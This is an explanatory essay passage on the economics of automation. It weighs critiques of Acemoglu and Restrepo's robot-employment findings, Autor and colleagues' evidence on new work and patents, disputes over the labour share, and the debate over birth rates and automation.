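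They also object that the model sets wages by supply and demand alone. If robots eliminate union jobs and the remaining workers lose bargaining power, wages fall further than the drop in demand for labour would explain. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the local changes in wages and employment to estimate how strongly people respond to lower pay, and their national figure depends on that estimate. If lost bargaining power caused part of the wage fall, both the estimate and the national figure are wrong.

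The third complaint is that local estimates miss jobs created elsewhere. This is true of the regression but only partly true of the trade model, which counts cheaper goods, the spending they free up and shared capital income. In the published version, these gains cancel about half of the local job loss. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that the model is meant to capture such gains, but they do not trust its assumptions. The model does leave out new kinds of tasks. Mishel and Bivens also mention the work of building robots, but this probably created few American jobs, since the ten largest robot makers listed in the German economists' 2017 column were eight Japanese companies and two of German origin.

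Finally, Mishel and Bivens argue that the national loss is small even if the model is right. The draft's highest total, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, is about 40,000 a year. The published total of 400,000 would be about 24,000 a year over the same period. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points between 2000 and 2016, twelve times the draft's national effect of robots. These comparisons are good evidence that robots did not cause most of America's employment problems, but they are weak evidence about the harm per robot, because the total can be small mainly because there are few robots.

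International data provide a check that does not depend on the model. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. According to Koch and colleagues' summary of that study, robots accounted for 15% of productivity growth and had virtually no effect on total employment. A total effect near zero can hide large losses in one sector and gains in another, as it did in Germany.

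### Whether the US finding is an outlier

The economics writer Noah Smith went further in *American workers need lots and lots of robots* (Noahpinion, 2022), writing that "essentially everyone" since 2017 had found that robots go with higher employment in the companies and areas that adopt them, contrary to Acemoglu and Restrepo.

Smith cites six studies. Mann and Püttmann used US patents, and Koch and colleagues surveyed Spanish firms. Dixon, Hong and Wu studied Canadian companies, while Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri studied a Finnish technology subsidy. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito covered four decades of robot use in Japan, and Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka looked at Japanese nursing homes. The table sorts the studies by what they compare and which technology they measure.

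| Study | What it compares | Technology | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito | Japanese industries and local areas | Industrial robots | Rose |
| Mann and Püttmann | US local areas | Automation patents of all kinds | Rose |
| Dixon, Hong and Wu | Canadian firms | Robots | Rose at adopters |
| Koch and colleagues | Spanish manufacturers | Robots | Rose at adopters, fell at rivals |
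| Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka | Japanese nursing homes | Robots used in care | Rose at adopters |
| Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri | Finnish firms | Many kinds of advanced equipment | Rose at adopters |

Four of the six studies compare firms or nursing homes, so they cannot show whether adopters' gains exceeded losses elsewhere. The Spanish study found losses at rivals, which Smith does not mention. The Finnish and patent studies also cover much more than robots, which matters because broader categories of equipment often complement workers. Bonfiglioli and colleagues say this is the likely reason a team led by Philippe Aghion found job gains in the same French data when it measured industrial equipment in general.

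The Japanese study by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito is the most direct challenge on the list. It measures industrial robots and, like the American study, compares industries and local areas, although Smith describes it as a study of companies. The German study, which Smith leaves out, also does both. In these three studies, employment fell in the United States, barely changed in Germany and rose in Japan, but three countries are too few to show that the American result is an outlier. By Acemoglu's account, car makers in countries including Germany and Japan redesigned jobs around the new machines, so robots may really have done less harm there.

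## Whether the task model undercounts new kinds of work

Acemoglu's explanation for Germany and Japan depends on new tasks, which the robot study does not measure. He and Restrepo estimated the reinstatement effect only indirectly, in a separate paper, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

### Inferring new tasks from the labour share

No statistical office lists every task in the economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from each industry's labour share. In their model, automation always lowers this share and new tasks always raise it. Changes in wages and the cost of capital can also move it, so they estimated and removed those effects. They treated the remaining change as a change in tasks, counting falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement.

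Suppose an industry pays workers 60% of its value added, and that share falls to 57% for reasons that wages and capital costs do not explain. At the same output, its workers earn 5% less in total, which counts as 5% displacement. Weighting each industry's result by its size and adding them up gives national rates.

| Effect on US labour demand per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
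| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net effect of changing tasks | −0.01% | −0.35% |

New tasks offset almost all of the labor demand lost to automation from 1947 to 1987, but only half of it from 1987 to 2017. Productivity also grew more slowly after 1987, so it did less to make up the difference.

To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automates or gains new tasks, not both. If automation lowers an industry's labour share by 10 points while new tasks raise it by 8, the data show only the net fall of 2 points, so the method counts 2 points of displacement and no reinstatement.

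The method misses 8 points of each effect in this example, so the difference between them is still right. The objection therefore doesn't change the estimated net loss of 0.35% a year, but it may change the explanation for it. The table attributes about two thirds of the deterioration after 1987 to faster displacement. But if the overlap hid 0.5 points of each effect before 1987 and only 0.2 points afterwards, displacement would have slowed from 0.98% to 0.90% a year. Reinstatement would have fallen from 0.97% to 0.55%, so a shortage of new work would explain the entire deterioration.

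The labour share can also fall because firms gain market power or workers lose bargaining power. The method would count either as displacement, which would distort the net figure too.

The task model includes new kinds of work, so an undercount would be a fault in the measurement. In July 2026, Acemoglu conceded to the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that "we did not have fantastic measures of new task creation" and said that David Autor and his co-authors had much better data.

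### Counting new job titles

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new work directly from job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and Census Bureau staff match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles. When a title that fits no entry keeps appearing, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The paper compares successive editions of the index up to 2018 and discards new entries that only reword old ones. The additions include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and sommelier in 2010.

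The index does not give the number of people in each job, so the authors had to estimate it. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assume that 5% of its workers do new work. By this estimate, about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

Acemoglu gave Cowen a lower figure, saying new tasks make up about 40% to 50% of the work Americans now do. He did not say how far back he was counting, and the share depends heavily on the starting year. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used people's actual job descriptions instead of an estimate in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* They found that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary.

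If both the 60% and the 18% were exact, titles added between 1940 and 1970 would have to account for about 42% of today's workers. That is possible, but the 60% is a rough figure. In the paper's own check of its method against individual answers to the 1940 census, occupations with more new titles had more people in new work, but the increase was less than proportional. Acemoglu's 40% to 50% is therefore plausible, although it does not match the published estimate.

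### Whether new work kept pace after 1980

Autor and colleagues investigated where new work comes from by comparing the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, which indicate what the occupation produces. Augmentation means that the patent makes this output better or more varied. A patent could count as both. A 1979 patent for a "wash-and-wear coat" counted as automation for laundry workers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians.

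New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. The employment estimates use breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to isolate changes in technology that current hiring could not have caused. With the most controls, 10% more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, and 10% more exposure to automation lowered it by 0.42%.

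This evidence strongly supports the model's distinction between technology that displaces workers and technology that creates work for them, because it does not rely on robot counts or labour shares. But the authors compared occupations within the same industry. If automation cuts costs and the whole industry hires more people, their estimate leaves out that gain, so it cannot show whether automation reduced total employment.

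The patents also cast doubt on the assumption that industries never automate and gain new tasks at the same time. Occupations with many automation patents also tended to have many augmentation patents. If industries follow the same pattern, the 2019 method understates both displacement and reinstatement.

New work probably did not keep pace with automation after 1980. Autor and colleagues found signs that automation's negative effect on labour demand grew stronger while augmentation's positive effect did not. They caution that their measures are too crude to be conclusive, since 200 patents do not necessarily represent twice as much automation as 100. Still, the result is consistent with the 2019 estimates, which came from entirely different data.

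Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. For people without a college education, new jobs in personal and health services replaced most of the lost middle-paid openings. A machinist who loses work to a robot may therefore gain little from new tasks, even if the country creates many of them.

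Trade and public spending, as well as technology, can affect how much new work appears. Occupations exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer new titles, even after controlling for augmentation patents and changes in employment. In counties where the US government commissioned large factories during the Second World War, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in 1950 than in similar counties, according to the MIT Stone Center. Trade may therefore explain some of the recent shortage of new tasks, which Acemoglu blames largely on choices about technology.

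### What counts as automation

In their US robot study, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effects on employment or wages from computers, other capital or general productivity growth. Mishel and Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute complain that the press ignored this finding. They define automation broadly, as new equipment or software that replaces human labour, and treat investment and productivity growth as signs of it. American firms almost certainly invest far more in other equipment than in robots, so Mishel and Bivens conclude that automation as a whole has been good for working-class Americans.

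Acemoglu and Restrepo read the same results as support for their model, which predicts harm from machines that take over tasks but not from ordinary investment. The data do not fully support either reading. One computer program may process invoices that clerks used to handle, while another helps an engineer design bridges. An average effect of zero could combine losses from the first with gains from the second, so it does not show that computers never displace anyone. It also does not show that computers created jobs, since thriving areas may buy more computers. The European instrument addresses that problem only for robots.

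The claim that automation displaces workers would be circular if economists called a technology automation only once it had eliminated jobs. The robot study avoids this because the International Federation of Robotics defines robots by what they can do, and the patent study avoids it by classifying inventions by their text. The inventions it classifies as automation include much more than robots, and they still reduced employment in the affected occupations. So displacement is not limited to robots, and Mishel and Bivens can be right only if gains elsewhere exceed the losses in those occupations.

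Mishel and Bivens also point out that investment and productivity grew quickly in the decades after the Second World War and again in the late 1990s, when wages rose for most workers, but slowly from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when wages stagnated. This is good evidence against the popular belief that faster technical progress explains stagnant pay. It does not count against the task model, because productivity growth includes the effects of new tasks and better tools as well as automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo name slower productivity growth as one cause of weak labour demand since 1987.

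### Whether automation lowers the labour share

Cowen objected to the narrow definition as well. He argued that new tasks come from machines and computers so often that it is odd to treat automation as separate. Acemoglu agreed "100 percent" that machines create tasks. He replied that displacement and task creation can advance at different speeds, and that displacement outpaced task creation when American industry adopted robots.

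The two economists thus hardly disagree about the facts, but the objection matters for policy. If the same inventions displace workers and create new tasks, a country that discourages the displacement may lose the new tasks too. The patent evidence counts partly against that premise, since automation patents did not bring new job titles to the occupations they affected. But this evidence could miss new work in other occupations. A robot that replaces welders, for example, may create work for the technicians who program it.

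Cowen's other objection is to a central prediction of the model, that automation lowers the labour share. He said that plenty of evidence shows automation leaving the labour share unharmed, and cited a new French study, *Does Automation Lower the Labor Share?* (2026). In it, Barany, Patel and Siegel used administrative data from 1994 to 2019 to test whether firms that automate more lose both routine jobs and labour share. They found no support for this. Within firms, the share of routine jobs and the labour share moved either independently or in opposite directions.

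Acemoglu said he did not know the study, but that the evidence from firms and industries is "very clear" that automation lowers the labour share. He said only the national picture is complicated, because business also shifts between different kinds of companies. His reply does not address the French result, which concerns changes within firms.

A stronger reply is that the French study infers automation from the loss of routine jobs, which can also result from outsourcing. Acemoglu and colleagues used data on actual robot purchases and found that the labour share fell significantly at French firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. But Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, found no change in the labour share when they studied a broader range of automation technologies in French manufacturing between 1995 and 2017.

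The evidence is therefore less clear than Acemoglu told Cowen. The prediction fits the French data on robots but not the broader French measures of automation, and Autor and colleagues note "prominent counterexamples" in recent research. Of the criticisms here, this one comes closest to challenging the model itself. Outsourcing or a loose definition of automation may explain the broader French results. But if researchers measured automation well and found that an industry's labour share did not fall, even though nothing else had raised it, the model would be wrong about how automation works.

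Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. Cowen said the US share had fallen only from 62% to 60% if you count pay in company stock, while Autor and colleagues cite a drop of about 6 points since the early 2000s. Using Cowen's figures, suppose output per worker starts at $100, of which the worker receives $62. If automation raises output to $110, a 60% share gives the worker $66. If output rises only to $102, the worker gets $61.20, which is less than before.

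Acemoglu accepts this, and told Cowen that automation could raise or reduce the real wage. Restrepo (2023) writes in *Automation* that the wage falls when productivity gains are modest and displaced workers cannot easily move to other tasks.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, there is a labour share at which wages are highest, and that it depends only on capital per worker. By their estimates, the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so further automation should raise wages. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Welders and machinists could still lose out while the average wage rises.

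### Low birth rates and the charge of inconsistency

In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott give automation a much more favourable role than it has in the robot study. They report that GDP per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates, and that wages grew faster in US commuting zones with lower birth rates. They argue that a scarcity of young workers leads firms to develop and adopt labour-saving technology, and show that places with lower birth rates produced more labour-saving patents.

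Smith, who had earlier called the robot result an outlier, says this contradicts Acemoglu's other work. If automation raises wages enough to make up for a shortage of young people, he sees little reason for the public to fear that it will push wages down. Smith accepts that a researcher's papers can have seemingly contradictory findings, but he objects to drawing both lessons at once. Acemoglu could answer that robots are a special case, but Smith says this would make the robot result much less important than it first appeared.

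When Cowen asked whether the two lines of work conflicted, Acemoglu agreed that the birth-rate paper offers "a more positive vision". He said that both use the task model, in which automation isn't bad in itself. In his view, automation can be very important for growth when it responds to a shortage of workers, provided that the country also creates opportunities for the remaining workers.

This reply works logically. If a robot does a batch of welding for $60, it saves 14% where welders are plentiful and charge $70, and 50% where they are scarce and charge $120. The larger saving creates more demand for labour in other work, and a scarcity of welders also leaves fewer people to displace. The same robot could therefore lower wages where welders are plentiful and raise them where they are scarce.

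Smith's criticism still limits what economists can conclude from the task model. Because the model allows either outcome, they cannot use it to predict the effect of the next technology without good estimates of its cost savings and the new tasks it brings. Smith cites Acemoglu's 2021 warning that artificial intelligence could push down wages without improving productivity, and a 2024 forecast that it would raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years. The task model allows wages to fall while productivity barely grows, but a technology with such small gains could not do much to support an ageing population.

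Smith also doubts the birth-rate evidence. The result for countries loses statistical significance once the authors control for factors such as initial education and urbanization. The result for US commuting zones holds up better, but it links birth rates in 1940 to wage growth between 1970 and 2020, when talented people and high-value industries may have been gathering in cities such as Boston and San Francisco. That would raise wages there whether or not firms automated. Local patents are also a poor guide to where firms use robots, since a robot patented in Boston may end up in a factory in Indiana. If Smith is right, the birth-rate paper does not show that automation raised wages, so it conflicts much less with the robot study.
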